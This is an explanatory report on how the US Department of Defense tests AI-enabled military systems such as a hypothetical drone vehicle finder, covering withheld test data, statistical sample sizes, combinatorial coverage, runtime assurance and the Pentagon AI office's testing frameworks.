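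A small gap between the two scores can also mislead. The Department of Defense warns that if the test data resembles the training data too closely, the result won't apply to conditions outside the training data. If the test data differs too much from the training data, the model may fail without testers learning much.

The balance between missed vehicles and false alarms depends on the score threshold, and the guidebook tells testers to check that the developer's balance matches what troops need. A unit searching for missile launchers may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a launcher, but that many may be too much for a unit with a single overworked analyst.

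### Who is the trusted agent?

The program manager must establish a "trusted agent" together with the operational and live fire testers, to support the development and maintenance of the test datasets. The testers then select and withhold the data in coordination with this agent. The manual's glossary does not define the role, and the text has no rule on who may fill it, who pays the agent or whom the agent reports to. Several arrangements would fit the wording:

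- *An office inside the program* would know the system and have the developer's data from the start. It would also answer to a manager who needs the system to pass on schedule, and its staff would deal with the developer every week.
- *The operational test agency* has no stake in a good result. But if it acted as its own agent, nobody outside the agency would check its labels, and it might be slow to admit that a poor score came from its own mistakes. The manual has the agency work with the agent, so the drafters probably had a separate body in mind.
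- *A government laboratory* may already have the data and the computers. AFRL's *COMPASE* describes an Air Force centre that has large databases of operational and laboratory data and has supported independent evaluations of more than 50 programs since 1999. The centre belongs to a directorate that develops sensor technology, so a laboratory of this kind could find itself keeping the test data for a model that its own colleagues helped to create.
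- *An outside company or research institute* could hire labellers quickly, but it might hope for more work from the program or sell labelled images to the developer as well. On major programs, the legal limits on contractors' part in testing would seem to exclude the developer and its subcontractors.

A laboratory that had no part in developing the model and is paid from outside the program would probably have the weakest conflict of interest, especially if the test agency checked a sample of its labels. The laboratory would also have to use the manual's definition of the independent dataset, because the paragraph on the test agency's own duties specifies only data "not used for training", which would allow validation images to be reused.

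### Access to the model and its training data

Testers withhold their own data from the developer, but they need to see the developer's. The program manager must give them access to the training data, its metadata (such as the place, date and sensor for each image) and the model's technical specifications. The Department of Defense also has test organisations work with the program manager on contract terms for a longer list, with enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance results:

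- With the *training and validation data*, testers can look for copies of their withheld images and see which conditions the developer never sampled.
- With the *architecture and trained parameters*, meaning the layout of the network and its weights, they can run the model on their own computers.
- With the *training settings*, they can repeat the training and see whether they get a similar model.
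- With access to the *developer's configuration records and computing environment*, they may be able to find out how many versions the developer tried before choosing one. That would help them judge how far tuning has inflated the shared score.

The contract determines how much access testers get to the developer's data and model. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense explains that the usual contract language predates the recent growth of machine learning, so a standard clause on "data" may not cover training, validation and test data, and one on "software" may not cover the model. Contracts under the ordinary federal procurement rules also presume that the government will generally not pay for data, while contracts outside those rules leave more room for negotiation.

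A program that discovers the omission after signing the contract has to bargain with a supplier it already depends on. Testers therefore need to be involved before the program asks for bids. The guidebook suggests starting with the government's notices asking industry what it could supply, since these shape what vendors expect to share.

Vendors may regard the details of their models, their development methods and the synthetic data they generate as valuable intellectual property, and resist sharing them. The department expects such reluctance to make testing longer and more extensive. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) write in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, an Institute for Defense Analyses presentation on the guidebook, that "Contractor IP will have to be contracted for." The guidebook also cites a GAO finding that the department had no AI-specific guidance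 for buying major systems with embedded AI. These warnings from test specialists and auditors don't show how often vendors have refused access.

One of the department's suggestions is to ask for bids with different levels of data sharing. The program could then add the cost of extra testing to a cheaper bid that keeps the training data secret, and compare the total with a more expensive bid that shares it. Testers would have to estimate that extra cost, which the guidebook describes as their essential contribution to contracting.

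### What can testers do with a closed model?

Sometimes a vendor lets testers query a model but keeps its weights secret. The testers can still calculate precision and recall on their own images. They can also use LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in output. For the vehicle finder, it might show that the score for a truck depends mostly on the truck's shadow.

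If the model runs on the vendor's computers, however, each query gives the vendor one of the withheld test images. To prevent this, the testers would need a sealed copy of the model on government hardware, and the contract would have to provide for that too. Closed commercial language models raise the same problem.

When the government cannot query a model separately from the equipment around it, the Department of Defense advises testing the whole system for the failures typical of machine learning. These include large changes in output after small changes in input, very poor worst-case performance, unwanted bias and emergent behaviour. Testers of the drone might fly it over the same trucks at slightly different heights and times of day, and note when the boxes disappear. The guidebook also recommends simulation for adversarial tests in such cases. But testers can't run the comparison in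 the worked example unless they can feed the model chosen images.

### Does withheld data make testers technically independent?

Withholding test data from a developer gives testers part of the technical independence that IV&V requires, because the developer can't tune a model to images it has never had. For the rest, testers need images, labels and simulators that don't come from the developer, and these are often hard to get for military systems.

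Withholding data for testing is harder when there is little of it. If only 300 images of a new enemy launcher exist, the model can't learn from any that the testers withhold. Security classification can make this worse, since the testers may have secret images that the developer's staff aren't cleared to see. A model trained without anything like those images may fail on them for that reason alone, and the testers may not be free to explain the failure to the developer.

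The guidebook acknowledges that security classification can limit the data available. For rare events, it says a statistically representative dataset is insufficient and may even be counterproductive, because success matters most under the most important conditions. The testers should therefore include more launchers than a typical patrol would meet, which makes their precision score a poor estimate of precision in the field.

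Labels are expensive because people have to produce them, so a program may be tempted to hire one company to label both the developer's and the testers' images. If the company's staff overlook tanks under netting, the model learns to overlook them too, and the independent test counts the omission as correct. The Department of Defense treats accurate labelling as part of verifying a dataset. It also expects testers to insist on being the authority that accredits the independent test data, or formally approves it for a specific use. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the department had not issued official guidance on how to meet its own requirements for checking and accrediting such data. On a test range, testers can avoid much of the labelling problem by parking the vehicles themselves and recording where they are.

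Synthetic data can fill gaps in the independent set, and the manual allows it. The danger is that the testers and the developer will use the same simulator. If that simulator draws every shadow slightly too sharp, the model may learn to rely on sharp shadows, which will raise its score on synthetic test images with the same flaw. Jordan and Sparrow therefore call synthetic data both a solution and a possible problem.

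The department recommends comparing real and synthetic data statistically, for example with principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most in a dataset. A large difference suggests a flaw in the synthetic data. A close match is weaker evidence that the synthetic data is sound because, according to the guidebook, neither developers nor operators typically know in advance which relationships in the data will matter to the model. Testers should also compare the model's performance on real and synthetic images, which requires at least some real images.

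Even a well-made withheld set becomes less useful with repeated testing, because the developer learns something about it from each reported score, and learns much more if testers describe the vehicles the model missed. After ten rounds of retraining and retesting, the withheld set is in effect another validation set. The manual prohibits sharing the data but doesn't limit how often testers may reuse it or how much detail they may report. It would help to enlarge the set over time, which the manual makes optional. Testers could also report only totals and keep one portion unused until the final test. The developer would then get less help fixing faults, so a program might release details from older portions and replace those portions with new data.

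Testing is hardest for an environment from which nobody has collected data. For example, the United States may have no drone images of a particular enemy's vehicles in wartime, with the camouflage and decoys the enemy would use. The developer and testers may then rely on the same intelligence estimates, even if they keep their files strictly separate. Planning scenarios and new kinds of examples make testers consider such conditions, but their images will still reflect what they imagine.

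According to the guidebook, testers generally lack metrics for judging whether a dataset matches the expected operating environment. They will probably have to rely on expert judgement until later tests produce results. Once the drone is in service, its images could make the independent set more realistic. The developer will also want those images for retraining, so the testers and the trusted agent will have to reserve some before the developer receives the rest.

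## How much testing is enough when not every case can be tried?

A withheld dataset lets testers measure a model fairly, but they still have to decide how many images and flights they need. The drone with the vehicle finder may fly over many kinds of terrain, in any weather and at various heights, and no test program can try every combination. The Pentagon justifies a limited number of tests partly by risk and partly by statistics. It bases the level of testing on how much would be at stake if the testers were wrong, and it uses statistical methods to learn as much as possible from each run.

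### Designing a test with few runs

Design of experiments is the practice of choosing test conditions so that an analyst can separate the effects of different factors. Suppose the test agency has eight flights to learn how height and time of day affect the number of trucks the drone's crew finds. It flies four times at low height in the morning and four times at greater height at dusk, and the crew finds fewer trucks on the later flights. The analyst can't tell whether the height or the light was responsible, because both changed together. Statisticians call such factors *aliased*.

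Two flights in each of the four combinations would solve this. The agency could compare the four low flights with the four high ones, and the four morning flights with the four at dusk, so every flight would be used in both comparisons. It could also see whether height matters more at dusk than in the morning, an effect called an *interaction*.

A neural network can fail between two conditions where it succeeded, so testers need to test it at more points than conventional equipment and pay more attention to combinations of conditions. The manual calls for test agencies to use recent scientific methods, such as combinatorial testing (explained below), but doesn't specify how many tests to run.

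### How many flawless trials does a claim need?

Suppose the agency wants to claim that the drone fails on fewer than 1 per cent of patrols, where a failure means that the crew misses an entire column of vehicles. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent patrols all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The agency wants that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, because otherwise an unreliable drone could too easily pass by luck. Solving for n gives the number of flawless trials needed for 95 per cent confidence:

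n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials with no failures. For a rate below 0.1 per cent, it takes 2,995. If the test plan allows one failure, the 1 per cent claim requires 473 trials. Thirty flights without a failure, a plausible number for a field test, only rule out failure rates above about 9.5 per cent at the same confidence level.

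The team needs the risk assessment to decide which failure rate is acceptable, because the formula can't determine that. If an analyst looks at every image, ruling out a failure rate of 10 per cent may be enough, which takes 29 trials without a failure. The team may need to rule out a much lower rate if the drone discards images that nobody has seen.

The formula for a test without failures suits rare and serious errors, such as labelling an ambulance as a missile launcher. When testers expect the model to miss one vehicle in ten, they instead estimate its recall, the share of vehicles it finds, with a margin of error. If the model finds 90 per cent of 400 vehicles, the margin is about three percentage points either way.

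All these figures hold only if the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of real use. Images from one flight aren't independent, because they show the same trucks in the same light through the same camera. If the model misses a truck in one frame, it will probably miss it again a second later, so in the extreme case 300 frames of one parked truck amount to a single trial.

Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per flight and r measures how closely results within a flight agree, from 0 (no more than by chance) to 1 (completely). If testers have 100 images from each of 30 flights and r is 0.2, their 3,000 images provide about as much information as 144 independent ones. The test may have looked large enough to support a claim of 0.1 per cent, but it is too small to support even a claim of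 1 per cent.

The count also applies to only one set of weights. Retraining can produce a different model even from the same data, so 299 successes by the old version don't establish the new one's failure rate. Testers can run the stored images through the new model, but they can't replay the flights, because what the crew did depended on what the old model showed them.

### The manual's two measures of adequacy

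The manual requires test agencies to define what counts as adequate operational testing, taking into account how heavily these systems depend on data. The Department of Defense gives two examples of suitable metrics but no threshold for either:

- *Diversity* is the degree to which the test dataset resembles or differs from the training dataset.
- *Data sufficiency* depends on whether the combinations of features found in the operating environment are present in the dataset.

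Testers need data that differs from the training data but still resembles real operations. A test set of blurred, upside-down images, for example, would differ greatly from the training data but would not resemble what a system would see on a real patrol.

For ordinary software, testers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, and safety-critical aviation software must meet a strict standard for this coverage. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, argue that this standard doesn't fit neural networks, where the input is what matters. Even perfect code coverage would reveal little about how a network responds to rare inputs. They also stress that accidents involve several conditions at once, and mention a camera that failed to recognise a white truck.

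The data sufficiency metric closely matches research on combinatorial coverage. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), at Virginia Tech and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined a way to compare two datasets by the combinations of features in each. Freeman later led a research team for the operational test office that included Lanus. According to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), the team also reviewed and edited six of the office's policy documents. The same report, published three months before the manual, calls test adequacy for machine learning "nascent".

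### Covering 54 pairs with nine tests

Suppose the testers of the vehicle finder choose four factors with three levels each: terrain, light, height and type of vehicle. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 full combinations. But there are only six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice has nine pairs of levels, such as snow with dusk. That makes 54 pairs. Each test contains six of them, so at least nine tests are needed, and the following nine are enough:

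| Test | Terrain | Light | Height | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Sun | Low | Truck |
| 2 | Desert | Overcast | Medium | Tank |
| 3 | Desert | Dusk | High | Launcher |
| 4 | Forest | Sun | Medium | Launcher |
| 5 | Forest | Overcast | High | Truck |
| 6 | Forest | Dusk | Low | Tank |
| 7 | Snow | Sun | High | Tank |
| 8 | Snow | Overcast | Low | Launcher |
| 9 | Snow | Dusk | Medium | Truck |

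If the model always fails in snow at dusk, test 9 will reveal it. A failure that needs three conditions at once may go undetected, because the nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples. Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures need only a few interacting factors. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, cite evidence for this from ordinary software. It is less clear whether the assumption holds for neural networks. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier uses of the method in deep learning aimed at coverage and did not model how the interactions affect a network's behaviour.

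Nine tests also provide little information about failure rates. To rule out a failure rate of 10 per cent in each of the nine conditions separately, the agency would need 29 flawless trials per condition, or 261 in all. Nine single runs cannot separate every interaction from the effects of the individual factors either. If the system fails test 9, the testers need more runs to learn whether the cause was the snow, the dusk or the two together.

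The same pairs can show what is missing from the training data. The measure, called *set difference coverage*, is the fraction of pairs in the test or mission data that do not occur in the training data. A value of 0 means the training data contains all of those pairs, and 1 means it contains none.

Suppose the developer has training images of every combination for desert and forest, but images from only one flight over snow, showing trucks from medium height in sunshine. The training set lacks six pairs: snow with overcast light, dusk, low height, high height, tanks and launchers. If the mission includes all 54 pairs, the missing share is 6 ÷ 54, or 11 per cent. If the unit will operate only in snow, the mission includes 36 pairs and the missing share is 6 ÷ 36, or 17 per cent.

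Either figure may sound more reassuring than it should, because 26 of the 27 full combinations with snow contain at least one missing pair. The share also counts a pair as present even if it appears in only one image. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center suspects that a model needs a minimum number of examples before it performs similarly across groups, but nobody yet knows how to find that number.

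### What did the coverage experiments find?

In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), Cody, Adams and colleagues trained a model to recognise aircraft in about 22,000 aerial images from southern California and tested it on about 10,000 from the north of the state. They described each image by twelve measures of colour and brightness, sorted each measure into three bands, and paired each band with the label "plane" or "no plane", giving 72 possible pairs.

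The southern images contained 60 of the pairs and the northern ones 67. Eight of the northern pairs (12 per cent) were missing from the south, and all eight involved planes, such as planes in very dark images. Only one of the 60 southern pairs (2 per cent) was missing from the north. The model trained in the south was about 93 per cent accurate in the north, five points below the target. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, report that a model trained in the north showed no such drop in the south. Accuracy thus dropped for the model whose training region lacked more of the other region's pairs, though results from two regions can't establish a general rule.

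The California team also tried to close the gap by adding northern images to the training data. Adding 157 images with the missing combinations raised accuracy to 97 per cent, while adding 157 random ones raised it to 95 per cent. But the team removed the added images from the test set. Removing 157 of the hardest images from a set of 10,000 could raise the score by up to about 1.5 points even if the model hadn't improved, so much of the two-point advantage may come from an easier test.

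In the 2022 experiment, researchers trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 images rotated to each of six angles. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its region on a map produced by a second network that groups similar images. Accuracy fell from 99 per cent on upright digits to 75 per cent at 30 degrees and 17 per cent at 90.

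| Rotation | Accuracy where training data contained all the image's pairs | Accuracy where at least one pair was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Images with pairs missing from the training data were therefore harder at every angle, but even with no pairs missing, accuracy was only 21 per cent at 90 degrees. The overall share of missing pairs was a poor guide to accuracy. The training data lacked between 5 and 10 per cent of the pairs in the rotated images, and this share did not rise steadily as accuracy collapsed. Only the share of training pairs absent from the rotated images rose steadily, from 4 to 28 per cent. A list of the missing pairs is probably more useful to testers than a percentage.

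Li and colleagues had earlier argued that most possible combinations of values never occur naturally, and that coverage did not correlate with errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues present their digit results as a refutation. They avoid the first problem by comparing two real datasets instead of counting all possible combinations. Both findings on correlation could be correct, because Li and colleagues measured activity inside the network, while Cody and colleagues measured features of the images.

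A third experiment tested which factors belong on the list. The researchers working for the operational test office first developed the method for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analysing imagery with AI, and repeated it on a public collection of aircraft images called RarePlanes. They trained 31 detectors, leaving out one level of one factor at a time, such as one season, and checked whether the omission affected performance. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day had a significant effect on precision, recall and a combined score. Season affected only recall. The camera's viewing angle had no significant effect, and neither did a randomly generated factor that the team included as a control.

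Such an experiment can save testers from using flights to test factors that don't matter. But it requires access to the training data, and the number of models to train becomes unmanageable if testers want to examine many factors or their combinations.

### Reusing evidence after the system changes

Restarting the count after every retraining would be expensive, especially for flight tests. The research for the operational test office proposes Bayesian methods, which combine old and new evidence. Testers begin with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate based on earlier tests or expert knowledge. They update it with new results, and the updated distribution becomes the prior for the next test. If the system or its environment changes, they give the older evidence less weight.

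Suppose the old vehicle finder completed 299 flawless trials. In a simplified calculation that counts each of these as half a trial of the retrained version, the retrained version needs about 150 flawless trials of its own to support the same 1 per cent claim. If each old trial counts as 0.9 of a new one, 30 are enough. But if retraining has raised the true failure rate to 3 per cent, the new model would still pass 30 trials without a failure about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for 150 trials.

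The choice of weight is therefore crucial, and the size of the change in the training data may be a poor basis for it. To base the weight on at least some evidence, testers could run both versions on the same stored images and count how often they disagree. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center compared several Bayesian ways of combining developmental and operational data on the reliability of Stryker armoured vehicles. It found a benefit, but the results were defensible only if the assumptions were careful and justifiable.

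Sequential methods save effort by choosing each test based on earlier results. In one demonstration, researchers tested a self-driving car's vision system in simulations of varying realism. Before each test, they weighed the expected reduction in uncertainty against the computing required. Their method took 17 tests and 1.61 units of computing to reach a set level of certainty. Using only the most realistic simulation took 10 tests and 4.34 units, and choosing tests at random took 12 tests and 3.07 units.

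The 63 per cent saving over the realistic simulation depends on knowing how often each cheap simulation gives the same result as the real system. The demonstration did not use a physical car, so it could not confirm those rates. The researchers also varied only the environment and left testing different versions of the AI for later work.

The same report recommends adaptive designs for electronic warfare systems that learn. These designs add runs where earlier ones showed large errors or erratic results. Test facilities often have only a few weeks and a couple of thousand runs for such a system. Concentrating on difficult conditions helps find faults but makes the system look worse than it would be in ordinary use, so testers who want to estimate a failure rate still need a separate random sample.

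### What if nobody thought of the factor that matters?

The main objection is that coverage includes only the factors somebody chose. The nine tests in the example leave out mud on the lens. If mud makes the model fail, covering all 54 pairs will not reveal it unless the lens happens to get dirty. The choice of factors mattered in the digit experiment. Early trials left out the map region, the only factor that changed much with rotation, and Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. They knew they had rotated the images, but operational testers may not know what has changed.

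Simulation can help testers try more factors with less effort. Under the manual, test agencies must combine live systems with simulated ones to explore how a system fails. The research for the operational test office included a virtual camera in which testers could damage pixels, dim the lens or change the resolution. These changes altered the performance of the detector that used the camera's images. But a simulator can't show the effect of mud if its builders left mud out. Its value as evidence depends on how closely it matches reality.

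Stress testing relies less on a list of factors. In *fuzz testing*, testers feed a system random and unexpected inputs. In *differential testing*, they compare similar systems and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. Two vehicle finders trained separately might disagree about images from a muddy lens, which would alert the testers even if nobody had labelled the images. But if both models learned from the same clean images, they may fail in the same way. Fuzz testing is limited because most random inputs look nothing like what a drone would photograph. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found that valid and meaningful test inputs remain difficult to produce.

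Monitoring the drone in the field can catch faults that both methods miss, because there it encounters real mud. The research team recommends combining coverage with measures of distance between datasets for this monitoring. But monitoring finds a fault only after troops have begun to depend on the system, and a few specks on the lens may not trigger a warning based on brightness and colour. Once crews report the problem, testers can add lens condition as a fifth factor. If it has three levels, the number of pairs rises from 54 to 90, and nine tests are no longer enough to cover them.

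## How are models tested before the operational test?

Long before a field test, testers can smear mud on a lens in a laboratory and run the vehicle finder behind it, while the contractor can still redesign the camera housing or add muddy images to the training data. Two Pentagon offices have published guidance on this earlier testing. The developmental test office issued a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and another on autonomous systems in September 2025. The AI office published a set of test frameworks in 2024, and also offers test software and a toolkit on responsible AI. The guidebooks focus on what testers should find out for the people who design, buy and use a system. The frameworks divide testing by its subject, which can be a model, a complete system, the people using it, or a whole mission.

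### Average and worst-case performance

The February guidebook deals with machine learning. The Department of Defense considers AI that follows hand-written rules "just software" for testing purposes, so standard software tests are enough. For a learned model, the department wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. A designed experiment can estimate the average, but its analysis assumes that performance changes smoothly between the tested points, so it tends to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. Testers have to search for the worst cases, for example by altering an image step by step in whichever direction lowers the model's score.

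Conventional equipment usually performs worse near known limits. Aircraft engineers expect abrupt changes near the speed of sound, and radio engineers know that conversation suffers badly when the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. No theory predicts where the vehicle finder will perform worse, and its failures may be scattered among conditions in which it mostly works. Testers then have to describe those failures in terms a crew can use, such as "don't rely on it over snow at dusk", rather than as a list of 400 images that the model got wrong.

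Failures are also hard to repeat. If a box disappears on one pass over a truck, a second pass will produce slightly different pixels and the box may come back. Testers should keep the raw camera data from every flight, because replaying the exact images may be the only way to reproduce the fault. After the model is retrained, they have to rerun the old tests and search for bad cases again.

### How results shape the use of a system

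Developmental test results should also influence the *concept of employment*, the plan for how a unit will use the system. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical detector that uses a learned model to analyse air samples. If the contract rewards only detecting attacks, training will produce a model that raises the alarm too readily.

A hypothetical detector takes a sample every ten minutes, or 144 a day. One version of its model detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean samples, or about 1.4 times a day. Troops who put on protective suits for nothing every day will soon ignore the alarm. Another version detects 95 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on only 0.01 per cent of clean samples, or about once in ten weeks.

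The second version looks better if an alarm makes everyone put on protective suits, but the first may be better if an alarm only starts a slower, more reliable test. Developers can't make that choice alone, because it depends on how commanders will respond to an alarm. The department suggests that developers train several trial versions with different penalties for each kind of error, so everyone can see the trade-offs. Testers should also warn the program manager when the contractor's incentives don't match the mission.

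Some of this work can begin before anyone has chosen a model. Testers can ask whether enough suitable data exists, whether the drone has the power, cooling and computing capacity to run a model of the likely size, and whether an analyst could realistically do what the plan requires. For autonomous weapons, developmental testers also contribute to the senior review before development, because officials must confirm then that the test plans are adequate and that the concept of employment accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

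### How far can testers see into a model?

Testers can usually see what a model does more easily than why. Many methods measure robustness by comparing the model's output for an ordinary input with its output for a slightly altered copy. For example, testers might darken an image by 2 per cent and check whether the model still draws its boxes in the same places. This works even on a model that nobody can interpret, but it covers only the alterations testers try.

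In some cases testers can go further and use *formal methods*, which are mathematical proofs about software, to set a limit on a trained model's worst error. For example, a proof might show that changing an image's brightness by up to 2 per cent cannot push the model's score for a particular truck below the threshold of 0.6. This result is stronger than any number of trials could provide, but it holds only for that kind of change to that image.

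Explanation methods such as LIME can sometimes show when and why a model fails. But the Department of Defense notes that work on explaining machines to their human teammates has focused on users and has limited value for planning tests or diagnosing faults. For example, an explanation can reassure an analyst that the model relied on the truck in one image to identify it, but a tester needs to know in which other images the model will rely on something else.

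The department, however, considers test outcomes alone insufficient when people and machines share decisions. Suppose the analyst sends the drone to an area because of an outdated report, and the model detects a convoy there from its long shadow. The mission succeeds, but its success is little evidence that the next one will. The department therefore wants testers to record what information the software and the operator each had, and to judge whether each decided for valid reasons. It acknowledges that building instruments to do this for the software is difficult early in development.

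### Checking the data and the model

The guidebook applies verification and validation to the data as well as to the model. Verification checks whether the data is suitable for training and testing any model of that kind, and validation checks whether it suits the mission.

| Feature of the data | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Accurate | Relevant to the mission |
| Format | Practical for training and evaluation | Not applicable |
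| Quantity | Enough to train the intended functions | Enough to cover the whole mission |
| Content | Consistent with current AI standards | Relevant to the mission |
| Statistics | Free from poisoning and unwanted bias | Representative of real inputs, and equivalent to them in operation |
| Lawfulness | Not applicable | Secrecy, ownership and privacy problems dealt with |

A dataset can pass one check and fail the other. For example, if people label every truck and every missile launcher as "vehicle", the labels are accurate but useless for a unit that must find launchers and ignore trucks.

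Synthetic data has to pass the same checks. The developer's data card should disclose it, along with every other transformation of the data, and validation then has to show that it is operationally equivalent to real data. Equivalence depends on the use. Computer-generated images might be good enough to teach a model to count trucks in daylight but not to tell a launcher from a decoy, because the generator gives both the same surface. Testers who accredit synthetic images for counting trucks shouldn't let the program reuse that approval for telling launchers from decoys.

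Model verification establishes that the model performs its task reasonably well on data it was not trained on. Model validation establishes that this performance is adequate for the intended environment and concept of employment. Accreditation is a separate approval decision, made by officials whom each part of the department chooses for itself and who may not be testers. Testers could therefore check a model carefully, and someone with a stronger interest in meeting the schedule could then approve it.

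### What does the autonomy guidebook add?

Removing the operator from continuous control also shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). A pilot can abandon a dangerous approach even if nobody foresaw the danger during testing, but an autonomous drone can do so only if somebody has built in that ability.

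The September guidebook covers military systems that act physically in the world, whether they use machine learning or complex hand-written rules. It leaves out decision aids that do not act physically. It would cover the vehicle finder as part of a drone that chooses its own route, but not if the finder only marked images for an analyst. The guidebook lists 13 challenges and 29 methods, with a matrix showing which methods address each challenge. The methods range from writing better requirements to testing after the military has accepted the system.

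One of them is *runtime assurance*, which the department had already explained in February. It pairs a learned model that performs well on average with a less capable but more dependable alternative. In the drone, the process might work as follows:

1. The sensors feed the learned flight software and a simple hand-written autopilot at the same time.
2. The learned software proposes a manoeuvre. The autopilot proposes to level out, climb and circle.
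3. A decision module checks whether the situation, the sensor input or the proposed manoeuvre lies outside what occurred in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the manoeuvre sharply.
4. If a check fails, the module sends the autopilot's command to the controls. It returns control to the learned software once the checks succeed.

Testers must now also check that the module recognises trouble in time. If the drone flies at 20 metres a second, the module and the switch together take one second, and the autopilot needs 60 metres to climb over a row of trees, then the module must start responding at least 80 metres before the trees. Testers also have to check that the autopilot can handle the situations in which it takes over, and look for harmful interactions between the parts. For example, the autopilot might climb to safety and hand control back to the learned software,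 which then dives at the same trees again.

Runtime assurance can nevertheless reduce the number of trials needed for a safety claim. Suppose the learned software completes 299 independent flights without once heading into danger. By the formula for flawless trials, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it does so on fewer than 1 per cent of flights. If the decision module then catches all of 59 staged dangers, they can claim with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent. Provided the autopilot always succeeds, accidents should then occur on fewer than 0.05 per cent of flights, or one in 2,000. Since either claim could be wrong, the combined confidence is at least 90 per cent. Testing the whole system directly would take about 4,600 flawless flights to support the same claim at 90 per cent confidence.

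The saving depends on the staged dangers resembling those the learned software gets into by itself. If the developer built the decision module from the same desert flights as the flight software, both may treat an unfamiliar snowfield as normal. The testers' 59 dangers would therefore have to include conditions that the developer did not supply.

### One detector, four kinds of test

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, announced its testing frameworks on 20 May 2024 (CDAO, 2024). The frameworks divide testing into four overlapping kinds, which CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines briefly. The table applies each kind to the vehicle finder, using invented faults.

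| Kind of testing | What testers evaluate | Fault it could catch | Why the other tests could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model and its data, within limits set by the system and mission | The model overlooks fuel tankers seen from directly above, in one image out of 1,000 | A few dozen flights may never produce such an image |
| Systems integration | Whether the model works reliably and securely with the other components | A retrained model numbers its classes differently, so the map software displays trailers as missile launchers | Model tests use the new numbering, the operator tests use a mock-up, and no trailers appear in the field test |
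| Human-systems integration | Whether the system helps people understand a situation, decide and act | Analysts stop looking at images in which the model has drawn no boxes | The first two tests involve no analysts, and the field test contains too few missed vehicles to show the pattern |
| Operational | Performance on representative missions against realistic adversaries | A confirmed sighting takes 12 minutes to reach the artillery, by which time the column has moved 8 kilometres | The other tests end when the analyst confirms the sighting |

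Model testers can use *metamorphic testing*, which checks a relationship between outputs instead of comparing each output with a known answer. If they rotate an aerial image by 90 degrees, the model should find the same vehicles in their new positions. They can run this check on thousands of unlabelled images. They can also compare the outputs of a new model and an old one on the same inputs. The AI office wants testers to assess bias, resilience and how well people can understand the model, as well as correctness.

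For systems integration, the office advises engineers to add AI components one at a time and test after each step. Each component should already have completed its tests alone, and the rest of the system should be stable. Otherwise, engineers would have to guess whether a drop in recall came from the model, a new camera or the software between them. If integration tests show that the model needs retraining, it goes back to the model testers first. Engineers may even need to train two AI components together if the components have to work together.

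The AI office uses "operational testing" more broadly than the law does, to cover any test under realistic mission conditions, including one that a developer runs during design. The February guidebook adopts the four-part scheme but calls this work "mission-informed" testing, which avoids confusion with the formal test by an independent agency. Testing a prototype in a training area early is good practice, but a program could mislead Congress or its own leadership by calling the event an operational test when the contractor ran it.

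### The AI office's software and toolkit

Testers need software to run such checks repeatedly. CDAO supplies some through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), an openly available collection of test tools. CDAO says these tools address model testing, reproducibility, traceability and the maturity of test software. Reproducibility means a second laboratory can repeat a test with the same data and settings and compare the results. Traceability means someone can later find out which version of the model and which images produced a score. In February 2024 slides, CDAO presented JATIC alongside code repositories, small tools and guides for common tasks.

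In July 2026 the AI office's website still listed JATIC and the frameworks as resources, but the listing does not show how many people maintain the software or how many programs use it. The operational test office has sponsored its own test software. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) describes a project with researchers at Virginia Tech to build a framework for running tests on AI, and links the project to the operational test office's strategy. It is unclear how much the two offices' efforts overlap.

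Shared tools save work and make results easier to compare, but they weaken technical independence. If the developer and the testers use the same program to calculate recall, and that program counts two boxes on one truck as two vehicles found, both will report the same inflated figure. The manual's requirement that test agencies independently accredit automated tools also applies to these shared tools. Developers can also tune a model to published robustness tests, just as they can to a shared test set.

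The Responsible AI Toolkit is a website that helps programs apply the department's five ethical principles, and it includes links to tools for detecting and reducing unwanted bias. In its 2024 manual, the Department of Defense requires testers to integrate their work into the toolkit's life cycle and refers them to the toolkit for how to evaluate the principles. The manual is binding, but it relies on a website that another office can edit. It is unclear whether the AI office was still maintaining the toolkit in 2026. If it has abandoned the toolkit, testers must still evaluate the principles but have no current instructions for doing so.

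### Testing the operator with the model

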